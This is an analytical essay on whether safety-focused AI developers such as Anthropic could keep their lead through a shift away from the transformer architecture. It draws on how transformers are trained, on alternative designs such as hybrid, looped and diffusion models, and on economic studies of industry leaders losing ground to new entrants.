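# Can safety-focused AI developers keep their position when architectures shift?

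## The developers, the transformer and what could be lost

Nearly all leading AI language models use one neural-network design, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Only a few companies, the frontier developers, train models at or near the highest level of capability, and some of them cite safety as a central reason they exist. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, is the clearest case. Its leaders hold that safety research has to happen at the frontier to do much good. But such a company has developed its skills, tools and safety methods around the transformer. An architecture shift is a change in the basic design of AI systems large enough that some of those skills, tools and methods may stop working. Whether a safety-focused developer could keep its position through such a shift depends on how much the design changes and on what "position"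 means.

### Who counts as safety-focused

A safety-focused developer is a frontier developer that names safety as a central purpose and publishes practices to serve it. The *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the purpose stated in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on other matters that go to a general shareholder vote. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and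 that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the company's adherence to its legal purpose depends largely on the founders' commitment to it.

The broadest check on the companies' conduct is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded each company in six domains. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). No company did better than a C- on existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling very advanced AI. The experts weighted the evidence at their own discretion, so the grades reflect judgment more than measurement. They support using the label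 "safety-focused" in a relative sense, since Anthropic does more than its rivals, but two of them are close behind and no company does well by the panel's standards.

The panel also complained, more sharply, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came near agreed danger limits. Other critics reject the label outright. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models, and then released Claude 3 Opus and successors that the company itself presented as advancing the frontier. The post advises job-seekers to treat Anthropic as an ordinary frontier lab. It is hard to establish what people heard in private, but Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is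 at least partly consistent with the complaint. It says that the company generally kept its capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up progress, and that in 2022 it used the first Claude for safety research instead of releasing it publicly.

### The argument for being at the frontier

In the same essay, Anthropic gives its main reason for building the systems it worries about: "we believe it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems". It argues that the most serious problems may appear only in models near human level, and that some safety methods work only with large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers against written principles. Researchers also have to see how methods change as models grow, since the models that matter most do not exist yet. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing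 evidence of that will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic adds that renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because training experiments and interpretability, which is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, require models that Anthropic develops itself.

Anthropic makes a different argument in Claude's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), it describes its position as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the frontier to developers who care less about safety. This bet depends on powerful AI arriving at roughly the same time whether or not Anthropic takes part, whereas the research argument requires access to leading models, whatever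 their design.

Critics deny this. They argue that a strong competitor gives its rivals a reason to hurry, so powerful AI comes sooner partly because the safety-minded company joined in. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objects that the essay contains no discussion of incentives, although founders, funders and employees all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". Matuschak also objects that it contains no account of how other labs will respond. Anthropic concedes the danger, describing a "difficult trade-off" between speeding up dangerous technology and being so cautious that careful researchers only ever study systems far behind the frontier.

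The incentives have grown since then. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and takes the share filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that Anthropic also warns investors in the filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This evidence suggests that holding a model back, as the company did in 2022, would now cost it far more. It does not prove that rivals would have gone slower without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

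### How a transformer works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network designed for translation, and today's language models keep its core design. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network replaces each token with a list of numbers (512 in the original base model) and adds a code for the token's position, because the next step would otherwise take no account of word order.

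That step is attention. From each token's numbers the network computes three further lists: a query, a key and a value. To process one token, it multiplies that token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, which gives a relevance score for each. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. In symbols:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

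Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. In "The dogs behind the old fence are barking", a network can give "dogs" a heavy weight when it processes "are", even though "fence" is closer. The original model ran eight of these calculations in parallel so that each could pick up a different relation between words.

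A small feed-forward network then processes each token's numbers separately. Attention and the feed-forward network together form one layer, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six layers, while large models now have dozens. After the last layer, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token.

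The transformer suits parallel hardware because it processes all positions of a training text at once. In a recurrent network, the older approach, step 500 cannot start until step 499 is finished. The larger of the original transformers needed only three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. But its attention layers need much more computation as texts get longer. For n tokens with d numbers each, an attention layer needs on the order of n²·d operations, and a recurrent layer n·d². If the text becomes ten times longer, attention needs a hundred times as many operations and recurrence ten times as many, which is why many engineers would like to use less attention.

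### How developers train one

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token in an enormous body of text and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make the correct token more likely. This teaches the network language and a great deal of knowledge. But as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

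Their remedy, which they developed at OpenAI, was to train the model on human preferences. Forty contractors wrote good answers for the network to imitate, then ranked competing outputs. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer people would prefer. They then applied reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score, to push the language model towards answers the reward model rated highly. Contractors preferred the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to those of GPT-3, which had the same architecture but 175 billion parameters.

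A later stage produces the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The Chinese developer DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) how to produce one without showing the model examples of human reasoning. The team gave a pretrained model problems with checkable answers and sampled 16 attempts at each. Attempts earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Training then made attempts that scored above the average for that problem more likely, and the others less likely. The responses grew steadily longer, the model began to recheck its steps, and its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

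Nothing in that reward favoured reasoning that people could follow, and this first version sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. For the released model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, accepting slightly worse performance. It also trained the model on preferences for helpful and harmless answers. Whether a chain of thought is readable therefore depends partly on the developer's choices, and making it readable can reduce performance. This matters for safety because an overseer can check readable reasoning for signs of trouble. A model's monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what it is doing, by this or other means.

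### From a swapped part to a different kind of system

People use "new architecture" for changes of very different sizes. The smaller ones replace a single component. *Bridging Technology and Humanities* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-R1, for example, is a transformer with a mixture-of-experts module. This module replaces a layer's usual single feed-forward network with many, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, which saves computation. Attention, token-by-token output and the training stages stay in place.

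A hybrid model replaces attention in many of its layers. In Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released in September 2025, three out of every four layers carry a running summary of fixed size through the text, much as a recurrent network does. The remaining layers use attention, which is better at looking up exact details. Most of the network therefore avoids the n² growth in computation on long documents.

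A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs the same layers several times per token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that Sebastian Raschka describes in a technical note, passes text through its 22 layers twice. It computes almost as much as a 44-layer model while storing the weights of only 22, and its developers found that further passes brought barely any gain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses the same idea. Raschka calls looping a "tiny architectural tweak", and as engineering it is a smaller change than a hybrid. The case for ranking it higher is that it could lead to models that write down less of their reasoning, because every extra pass adds computation that nobody can read as text. Raschka replies that building a larger model has the same effect. That seems right for two passes, but less obviously right for Huginn, an academic model that its developers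 trained with up to 32 passes and ran with 64, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*.

A text-diffusion model starts from noise or blanks and revises a whole passage over several rounds until it is readable, instead of writing one token after another. Google DeepMind presented an experimental model of this kind, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. The network that revises the text can still be a transformer, but reasoning no longer has to come before the answer.

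Systems that are not language models are the furthest from current practice. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video by predicting missing parts of a scene in an internal code, without words, and Meta's researchers used it to plan the movements of a robot arm. Such a system has no chain of thought to read. It also lacks pretraining on text, which Anthropic believes already teaches language models a lot about human values. V-JEPA 2 is still built from transformer layers, however, so a developer can move away from language models and keep using the transformer.

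### Four things a developer could lose

A developer's technical lead is how far its best model is ahead of its rivals' best. Leads in AI are short even without an architecture shift. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (spring 2026) describes how, in little more than half a year, the top position passed from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic, with OpenAI closing in again.

Revenue does not closely follow which developer has the best model. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic went through what Mowshowitz calls a rough patch in relative model quality, but its revenue still grew 45% over three months, to $16.8 billion. A company with that income can stay in business for a while without the best model. It is uncertain how long, because several business leaders told Axios that their technology teams avoid long commitments to any one model so that they can switch.

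A developer's safety methods could become useless while the company prospers. If it led the market with a model that wrote down little of its reasoning, its tools for checking written reasoning would be of little use. Conversely, a company could fall behind commercially while its published methods kept working in the models of the companies that overtook it.

Influence is what a developer gets others to do, by example, through research or through law. Example can encourage caution or discourage it. The Future of Life Institute notes that when the four leading companies retreated from their pause pledges, some cited what competitors might do. Laws depend less on who is ahead. Anthropic opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It endorsed SB 53, which took effect in 2026 and which Lansing considers far weaker. SB 53 would stay in force if Anthropic dropped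 to fifth place, though Anthropic would probably have less say over whatever replaces it.

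## The case that new companies will overtake today's leaders

So far the lead in AI has passed among a few large developers, all of which build transformers. Some researchers think the next important design will come from a company that is new to the field or well behind the leaders, and that today's leaders will respond too late. That would hurt Anthropic's strategy for influencing the industry as well as its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company raises the standard for the whole industry. In a reply to a critic that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei writes that the forces behind this race are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier".

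Much of the case that new companies will overtake today's leaders comes from research on older industries, where competent leaders lost their place to rivals whose products they could have built themselves.

### When the parts stay and the links change

Economists had long divided innovations into incremental ones, which improve an existing design, and radical ones, which depend on new scientific or engineering principles. Leaders usually profit from incremental innovation, while radical innovation often lets new firms in. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, argued that this division misses some of the innovations most damaging to leaders. In the mid-1970s, competitors brought out much smaller and more reliable copiers that needed little new science. Xerox, which had invented the core technology of the plain-paper copier, took almost eight years to produce a competitive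 machine and lost half its market share. RCA's engineers built a prototype transistor radio in the 1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony then entered the American market with a transistor radio and for years used technology licensed from RCA.

Henderson and Clark explain these cases by separating knowledge of the ideas behind each part of a product (component knowledge) from knowledge of how the parts work together (architectural knowledge). An innovation can make one, both or neither obsolete. Most of their examples concern a company that makes large electric ceiling fans, but their example of modular innovation comes from telephones.

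| | Ideas behind the parts stay | New ideas replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Links between parts stay | Incremental: a better fan blade | Modular: a digital dialling device instead of an analogue one |
| Links between parts change | Architectural: a portable fan | Radical: central air conditioning |

A portable fan has much the same blade, motor and controls as a ceiling fan. But its parts are smaller and sit together in the room, so motor size, blade size and housing weight affect each other in ways that ceiling-fan engineers never had to consider.

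Henderson and Clark use "architectural innovation" much more narrowly than people in AI use "new architecture". Their term covers only changes in how existing components are linked, as when a maker of ceiling fans moves to portable fans. Recurrent depth fits this definition well, because the layers stay the same and only the route through them changes. A learning algorithm with no transformer in it would be a radical innovation in their terms. Henderson and Clark stress that the differences between these categories are matters of degree.

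Their explanation of why leaders struggle starts with how an industry settles on a design. Early cars had petrol, electric or steam engines, and some had tillers instead of steering wheels. Once makers and buyers accept a dominant design, engineers stop reopening the basic choices and concentrate on improving the parts. The firm's organisation then comes to mirror its product. A fan company, for example, sets up a blade group and a motor group, which report to one manager and meet every week because blades and motors affect each other. People also develop information filters. Those who design the controller learn that they need to know the motor's torque and power but can ignore its materials. Engineers acquire habits too, such as looking first at the motor and housing when a fan is too noisy. These structures, filters and habits save effort, and after a while nobody thinks about them.

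When the links change, the blade and motor groups keep meeting, but they may be discussing the wrong things, and their filters lead them to ignore the evidence of it. Even after managers recognise the change, they have to work out which habits to drop. One carmaker's engineers had this problem in the 1970s, when they used their traditional methods to design a hood in a new high-strength steel and found that it vibrated with the engine. The methods had worked well with ordinary steel, "although no one knew quite why". An entrant has no such legacy and can organise itself around the new design from the start.

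### Four changes of leader in chip-making machines

Henderson and Clark tested the idea on photolithographic aligners, machines that shine light through a patterned mask onto a coated silicon wafer to make computer chips. They collected cost and sales data on every product development project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. Kulicke and Soffa sold the first successful aligner in 1965 and held nearly all of a very small market for nine years, until Cobilt and Kasper replaced it. The core technologies hardly changed after that, but four architectural innovations followed, and a new firm took the lead each time.

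| Generation | How it works | Largest share | Share of an earlier leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | The mask touches the wafer | Cobilt 44% | – |
| Proximity | A small gap separates mask and wafer | Canon 67% | Kasper 8% |
| Scanner | Mirrors scan the mask's image across the wafer | Perkin-Elmer 78% | Canon 21% |
| First stepper | A lens projects the image onto one area after another | GCA 55% | Perkin-Elmer 10% |
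| Second stepper | Larger lenses, with a fresh alignment at each site | Nikon 70% | GCA 12% |

The percentages are shares of all inflation-adjusted sales of each generation up to 1986, so a company's share in a single year could be much higher. Kasper made 17% of contact aligner sales over the whole period but supplied about half that market in 1973. The second stepper was still new when the data end, so Nikon's 70% is the least certain figure.

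Kasper sold the first aligner with a proximity setting, in 1973. In a contact aligner, the gap-setting mechanism only separates the mask and wafer while the operator lines them up, so small errors hardly matter. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right height and exactly parallel to the wafer during the exposure, and its accuracy depends heavily on how it fits with the rest of the machine. Kasper's engineers slightly modified the old mechanism. When customers complained about accuracy, the company blamed errors in processing, which it believed had caused most of the problems with its contact aligners. When Canon introduced a rival machine, a Kasper team judged it by the criteria they had developed for contact aligners and pronounced it "merely a copy" of their own. They missed the redesigned gap mechanism because they did not consider it important. Kasper's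 sales declined until it left the industry in 1981.

Perkin-Elmer's engineers correctly forecast how fast each of the stepper's components would improve, but failed to see that better lenses and better light-sensitive coatings would together give the stepper a decisive advantage. GCA, which beat Perkin-Elmer, later called Nikon's stepper a copy too. Even when GCA understood the threat, its engineers were organised by component, and few were responsible for how the components interacted.

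Kasper's misreading of Canon's machine only partly explains its decline, because the company also had manufacturing problems and rapid changes of top management. Many interviewees were recalling events from a decade earlier and already knew who had won. The winners were established companies with money and long experience in optics. Canon and Nikon made cameras, and Perkin-Elmer was a large instrument company. The study is therefore better evidence that leaders lose their place than that small new firms take it. A study of one industry also cannot establish how often either happens, which later statistical studies tried to measure.

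### Good customers and secure profits

Kasper failed to recognise a better machine, but Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, studied leading companies that recognised the new product and turned it down. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he argued that they turned it down because they listened to their best customers.

His main example is the disk drive. In the 1970s the leading firms sold 14-inch drives to makers of mainframe computers. Around 1980 new companies introduced 8-inch drives that held 40 megabytes at most, when mainframe makers wanted at least 300. The new companies sold them to makers of minicomputers, who cared more about physical size. But the capacity of the small drives grew by more than 40% a year, enough to take a 40-megabyte drive past 300 megabytes in six years. By the mid-1980s the 8-inch drive was good enough for the cheaper mainframes. Two-thirds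 of the 14-inch makers never launched an 8-inch drive, the rest were about two years late, and eventually all of them left the business.

Seagate followed this pattern first as a newcomer and then as a leader. It began in 1980 with a 5.25-inch drive that was too small for minicomputers but suited the new desktop computers. By 1985 its engineers had working prototypes of a 3.5-inch drive. The marketing staff showed them to Seagate's main customers, who made desktop machines and wanted more capacity, and the company shelved the project. Former employees of Seagate and another drive maker founded Conner Peripherals, which sold 3.5-inch drives for portable computers. When drives shrank again, to 2.5 inches, Conner kept its lead because its customers already made portables and wanted smaller drives. Christensen argues that a leader is in much more danger from a new product its existing customers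 don't want than from a difficult new technology they do want.

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow identified a simpler reason for leaders to hold back, now called the replacement effect. Suppose a leader earns 10 from its current product and would earn 12 from a new one. It gains only 2, because the new profit replaces the old. An entrant that earns nothing now and would earn 5 from the new product gains all 5. If development costs 3, the entrant should go ahead and the leader should not, even though the leader would earn more than twice as much from the finished product. The entrant also has reason to take more risk. If an attempt costs 1, it is worthwhile for the leader only when the chance of success is above 50%, but for the entrant when it is above 20%. Since most attempts at a new AI design will probably fail, this is a reason to expect more of them outside the leading companies.

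The arithmetic is based on the leader keeping its profit of 10 if it does nothing. If the leader expects an entrant's product to cut that profit to 5, the new product is worth 7 to the leader, more than the entrant would gain. So Arrow's argument depends heavily on the leader being complacent about the threat.

### The researchers who expect a new design

This applies to AI only if there is a better design to find. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks there is. In a podcast interview in late 2025, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, in which companies used the same recipe at larger scale, and predicted a return to an "age of research". His reason was that current models generalise much worse than people. They need far more examples, he said, and can do brilliantly on a test and then fail at a similar everyday task. *The Post-Transformer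 Era* quotes him as saying that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", until there were "more companies than ideas". This fits Henderson and Clark's idea of a dominant design.

Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer and a co-founder of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, thinks the field is in a "local minimum", where every small step makes things worse although a better solution exists further away. Because today's models work so well, he says, it is "too easy for people to sweep these problems under the carpet". He has compared this to the years before 2017, when researchers kept publishing small improvements to recurrent networks, most of which the transformer then made irrelevant. Sakana AI's alternative, the Continuous Thought Machine, is a network that can keep computing for as long as an input requires and represents information in how the activity of its neurons synchronises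 over time.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found his own company, calls language models a dead end on the way to human-level AI. He argues that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at one in a thousand, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and under 1% for 5,000. But the formula holds only if errors are independent and irreversible, and models now recheck and correct their own steps, as DeepSeek-R1 learned to do. His better argument is about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes deliver some two megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as the text used to train a large language model. LeCun concludes that systems have to learn how the world works from video and similar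 input. However, much of that visual data is repetitive, and children who are born blind still learn to reason well, so the comparison doesn't prove that text is insufficient.

Jerry Tworek's change of mind is perhaps the most telling evidence, because he helped develop the current approach. At OpenAI he was a self-described maximalist about reinforcement learning, and in 2024 he thought that artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work, might arrive in 2025. He left in January 2026 to pursue research that he considered hard to do there, and founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese account of their views by 机器之心, explains why Tworek changed his mind. Developers design training tasks for the abilities they want and test models on similar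 tasks, so scores rise steadily. But users' problems are vaguer and keep changing, and developers have to train the model further for each new kind of failure.

Tworek says current models can't keep learning after release. A model can use new information that a user puts in its context, but only until the context fills up or the session ends. Developers can keep adjusting its weights, but this takes a lot of data and computation and can damage abilities the model already had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Tworek wants an architecture that contains its own procedure for learning from experience. Anil objects that a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, up to about a hundred, and regards the chain of thought as a patch that adds computation by writing more tokens. Neither founder insists on dropping the transformer altogether.

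Today's leaders are working on the same problem, which counts against the idea that only outsiders can see it. Google researchers have built a design called HOPE. *The Post-Transformer Era* describes it as having several learning loops that run at different speeds, with the slower ones guiding the faster. The researchers demonstrated it at about 1.3 billion parameters, far below the size of a frontier model.

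Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, describes the most extreme version of this case in *Foom & Doom* (2025). The human brain is proof that some learning algorithm can master language, invent science and run companies on very little power and data. Byrnes expects that algorithm to be fairly simple, partly because the cortex seems to use similar machinery for very different tasks. He thinks language models don't have it and won't acquire it through scaling. He expects that once someone finds it, training will need surprisingly little computing power. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in essentially every field, would take at most 30 person-years of research. A small team could then overtake everyone before the leaders understood what it had. The argument depends on that last stretch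 of research being short. In deep learning, years of engineering after the initial idea have usually improved results, as they did with the transformer. Byrnes would answer that current methods need so much engineering because they lack the right algorithm, but nobody can check this until someone finds it.

Sutskever, Jones, LeCun and Tworek all run or co-founded companies that depend on their being right about this. They are also unusually well informed, and some of them gave up senior positions to make the bet. Language models have improved much since Sutskever and Jones made their remarks, so anyone who took them to mean that scaling was finished was wrong. Jones's point still holds, because a design can keep improving while a better one goes unexplored. But the arguments that current models lack some abilities are considerably stronger than the arguments that a new company will supply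 them.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 contains about 94 pages of risks to the business. Competition is among them, as Nolan notes, but most companies give the same warning when they first sell shares. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves the core of its plan, "closing the loop", which means using AI to carry out the research that produces better AI. The company evidently does not expect its present models and customers to protect it for long.

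That gives some support to people who expect an upset, though the danger Anthropic describes is a rival that automates research sooner, which could easily be another leader. Automated research might also make a leader quicker to find a new design, or slower if the models doing the research have absorbed the field's current assumptions. Anthropic says in the prospectus that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". If those models judge ideas by the standards of the transformer literature, they could act as the kind of information filter that misled Kasper, but faster and on a larger scale. This is speculation, but a company could test it by checking whether its research agents reject unusual designs that later work.

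### How much of an AI lab depends on the transformer

An AI lab has some architectural knowledge that a new design would make obsolete. Its engineers know how fast to adjust the weights, how to stop a long training run from failing and how much a model should improve with ten times the computation. They learned most of this by trial and error on transformers. The software for running models is specialised too. It stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that attention can reuse them, which a design without attention would not need.

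A lab's organisation may matter more than its software. A typical lab pretrains a model and then hands it on for reinforcement learning, which is convenient when the boundary between the stages is stable. Anil argues that a new architecture has to suit both stages and the hardware from the start, and Core Automation has put its architecture, optimisation and systems staff in one team to avoid internal boundaries, as 机器之心 reports. GCA's engineers would have benefited from such a team. Benchmarks are the obvious information filter. If a lab compared a model that learns on the job with a conventional one on a fixed set of exam questions, the conventional one might win, and the lab could miss the feature that mattered, as Kasper did.

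Other assets would transfer easily. Training text is useful to almost any system that handles language, and general machine learning skill is useful for nearly everything. Most proposed designs run on the same processors, and Anil himself thinks that an architecture which runs badly on real hardware has no practical value. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering, listed an in-house chip team among Anthropic's recent investments. A chip takes years to develop, so its designers have to guess which calculations future models will need. Designing for large matrix multiplications is fairly safe, and safer than designing for attention specifically.

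The comparison with disk drives is weakest when it comes to customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, and adds that the lead could be fleeting. Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026) put business customers at 80% of the company's revenue, with more than a thousand of them paying over $1 million a year, and estimated that existing customers spend at least 40% more each year. In Christensen's account, good customers like these keep a leader committed to its old product. But Anthropic's customers buy finished work such as code and documents, and few of them care what kind of network produces it. If a new design does the same work better, Anthropic can sell it to the same people, as Conner did with the 2.5-inch drive. The danger would come from a system that started out worse at office work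 and was sold to different customers, perhaps robot makers or people who want an assistant that learns their habits over years.

The replacement effect also looks fairly weak here, because AI companies make their own products obsolete every few months and have modest profits to protect. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter of 2026 at 11%, or somewhat under $2 billion in profit. Its commitments to buy computing power are a bigger reason to prefer the current path. They make sense if better AI keeps requiring more computation, but an algorithm as efficient as the one Byrnes expects would leave Anthropic paying for a lot of capacity that no longer gave it an advantage.

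## The case that today's leaders will absorb the change

Anthropic's computing commitments look much better if a new design needs as much computing power as the transformer does. The leaders would then control much of what the new design's inventor lacked. On this view, it hardly matters who finds a better design, because the leaders can copy it, buy the company that found it or hire the people who understand it. A leader may also have more to lose than an entrant has to gain, which gives the leader a reason to move early.

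### What staying ahead is worth

The leader in Arrow's example holds back because nobody threatens its profit. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modeled what happens when an entrant does threaten it. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, likens their model to an auction. The leader and the entrant both spend money on research, and whichever spends more is certain to get the patent. The patent permanently keeps everyone else out of the new technology.

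Suppose that in Arrow's example the entrant's success would cut the leader's earnings from 10 to 4. The leader would earn 12 if it secured the new product first, so doing that is worth 12 − 4 = 8 to the leader and still only 5 to the entrant. The leader can outbid the entrant because competition lowers prices. Two competing companies would earn only 4 + 5 = 9 between them, while a single company controlling the market would earn 12, and the difference of 3 is the leader's advantage in the bidding.

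Most real cases lie somewhere between Arrow's and this one. Let q be the chance that the entrant succeeds when the leader doesn't. Without the new product, the leader can expect a profit of 4q + 10(1 − q), so the new product is worth

12 − [4q + 10(1 − q)] = 2 + 6q

The leader's incentive is Arrow's 2 when q is zero and Gilbert and Newbery's 8 when q is one. It exceeds the entrant's 5 when q is above one half, so with these profits the leader has the stronger incentive only if it thinks a rival will probably succeed.

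Jennifer Reinganum objected in 1983 that research is never as certain as an auction. In her model, spending more raises the chance of a discovery in each period but doesn't guarantee one. If the innovation is drastic, meaning that the old product no longer limits the new one's price, the leader invests less than the entrant. In the example, either firm would earn 12 if it won and nothing if it lost. The new product is then worth 12 to the entrant but only 2 + 10q to the leader, where q is the entrant's chance of success. The leader's figure is below 12 unless the entrant is sure to succeed. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) concludes that the leader will lose the patent more often than it wins it. Gilbert replies that the leader's advantage can return when the old technology is a close substitute for the new one. In some plausible numerical examples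 he gives, the leader invests more than twice as much as the entrant.

In AI, this favours the leaders when the change is modest. If a new design did the same office work somewhat better or more cheaply, transformer models would still be a close substitute, and every leader would expect some rival to adopt the design soon. An algorithm like the one Byrnes expects would meet both of Reinganum's conditions, since nobody knows whether a given attempt will succeed, and success might make today's models nearly worthless. The leaders' estimate of q is probably also low in that case, because most of them don't think such an algorithm is close.

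Besides outbidding an entrant, a leader can also keep its market by buying the patent after the entrant has won it. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that the model rests on a tacit assumption that the winner cannot sell its patent. If it can sell, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race, but the leader may still end up with the product. In the example, the patent is worth 5 to an entrant that keeps it and 8 to the leader, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* similarly predicted in late 2025 that the giants might eventually buy promising start-ups that ran short of resources. Competition authorities could stop some of these purchases. According to Gilbert, American agencies cited effects on innovation in 41 of the 109 mergers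 they challenged between 2000 and 2003.

### Does experience with transformers count?

In Reinganum's model, a company's past research doesn't affect its chances of success. Fudenberg and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, observed that this is hardly a race, because nobody can pull ahead. If experience counts, and a company is sure to succeed once it has done enough work, even a small lead can be decisive. The follower knows that the leader can always speed up in time, so it gives up. Gilbert compares the leader to a sailing boat that stays in front by blocking the wind of the boats behind it. When success depends more on luck, a follower can catch up with or overtake the leader, and a leader with a lot of accumulated knowledge may be tempted to ease off.

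Much therefore depends on whether years of work on transformers count as experience with whatever comes next. In *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, Tushman and Anderson (1986) drew the distinction that later researchers have mostly used, between competence-enhancing changes, which build on what firms already know how to do, and competence-destroying changes, which require new skills and knowledge to develop and make the product. They predicted that the first kind would strengthen the leaders and that the second would let in new firms and rearrange the industry. Data on airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers supported these predictions, although the airlines had gone through no competence-destroying change, so only the first prediction could be tested there.

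Most designs developers are now trying at scale look competence-enhancing. A lab that builds a hybrid or looped model still needs to know how to clean text, keep a long training run stable and apply reinforcement learning. A lab that built a text-diffusion model would have more to relearn, because software and training methods that assume tokens are generated one after another would no longer fit. A system that learned continuously, without separate training stages, would make far more of a lab's knowledge obsolete.

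Henderson and Clark would warn that a change that looks small can still damage knowledge that nobody notices. Recurrent depth is an architectural innovation in their sense, so it is a fair test. If the reports about GPT-6 Astra are right, one of the leaders put recurrent depth into a flagship model before any newcomer used it to overtake the field. That would support the view that leaders can absorb such changes, though it is only one case, and an easy one.

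### Why inventors lose the profits

Even an entrant that is first with a new technology may not earn much from it. In *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, Teece (1986) asked why the profits from an invention so often go to other companies. His main example, described at length in the revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, is the CAT scanner. An engineer at the British company EMI invented it and shared a Nobel Prize in 1979. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973. It was more sophisticated than anything hospitals were used to, so they needed a lot of training and servicing, and EMI could provide little of either. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had service networks and good reputations. They took EMI's machine apart, copied its essential features and improved on it. EMI had lost the lead by 1978 and needed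 a rescuer by 1979.

Teece's explanation begins with how easily others can imitate an invention. A secret recipe such as Coca-Cola's is easy to protect. He puts the simplex algorithm, a mathematical procedure for solving optimisation problems, at the other extreme because anyone who understands it can use it. A neural-network architecture is much closer to the algorithm than to the recipe, at least once outsiders know how it works.

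When imitation is easy, success depends on complementary assets, which are the things a firm needs besides the invention to profit from it. Teece calls these assets generic if they need no tailoring to the invention, like most of the equipment in a running-shoe factory. He calls them specialised if they depend on the invention or it depends on them, and cospecialised if the dependence runs both ways, as with the repair shops that Mazda needed for its rotary engine. An inventor can rent generic assets, but the owner of a scarce specialised one can demand a large share of the profit.

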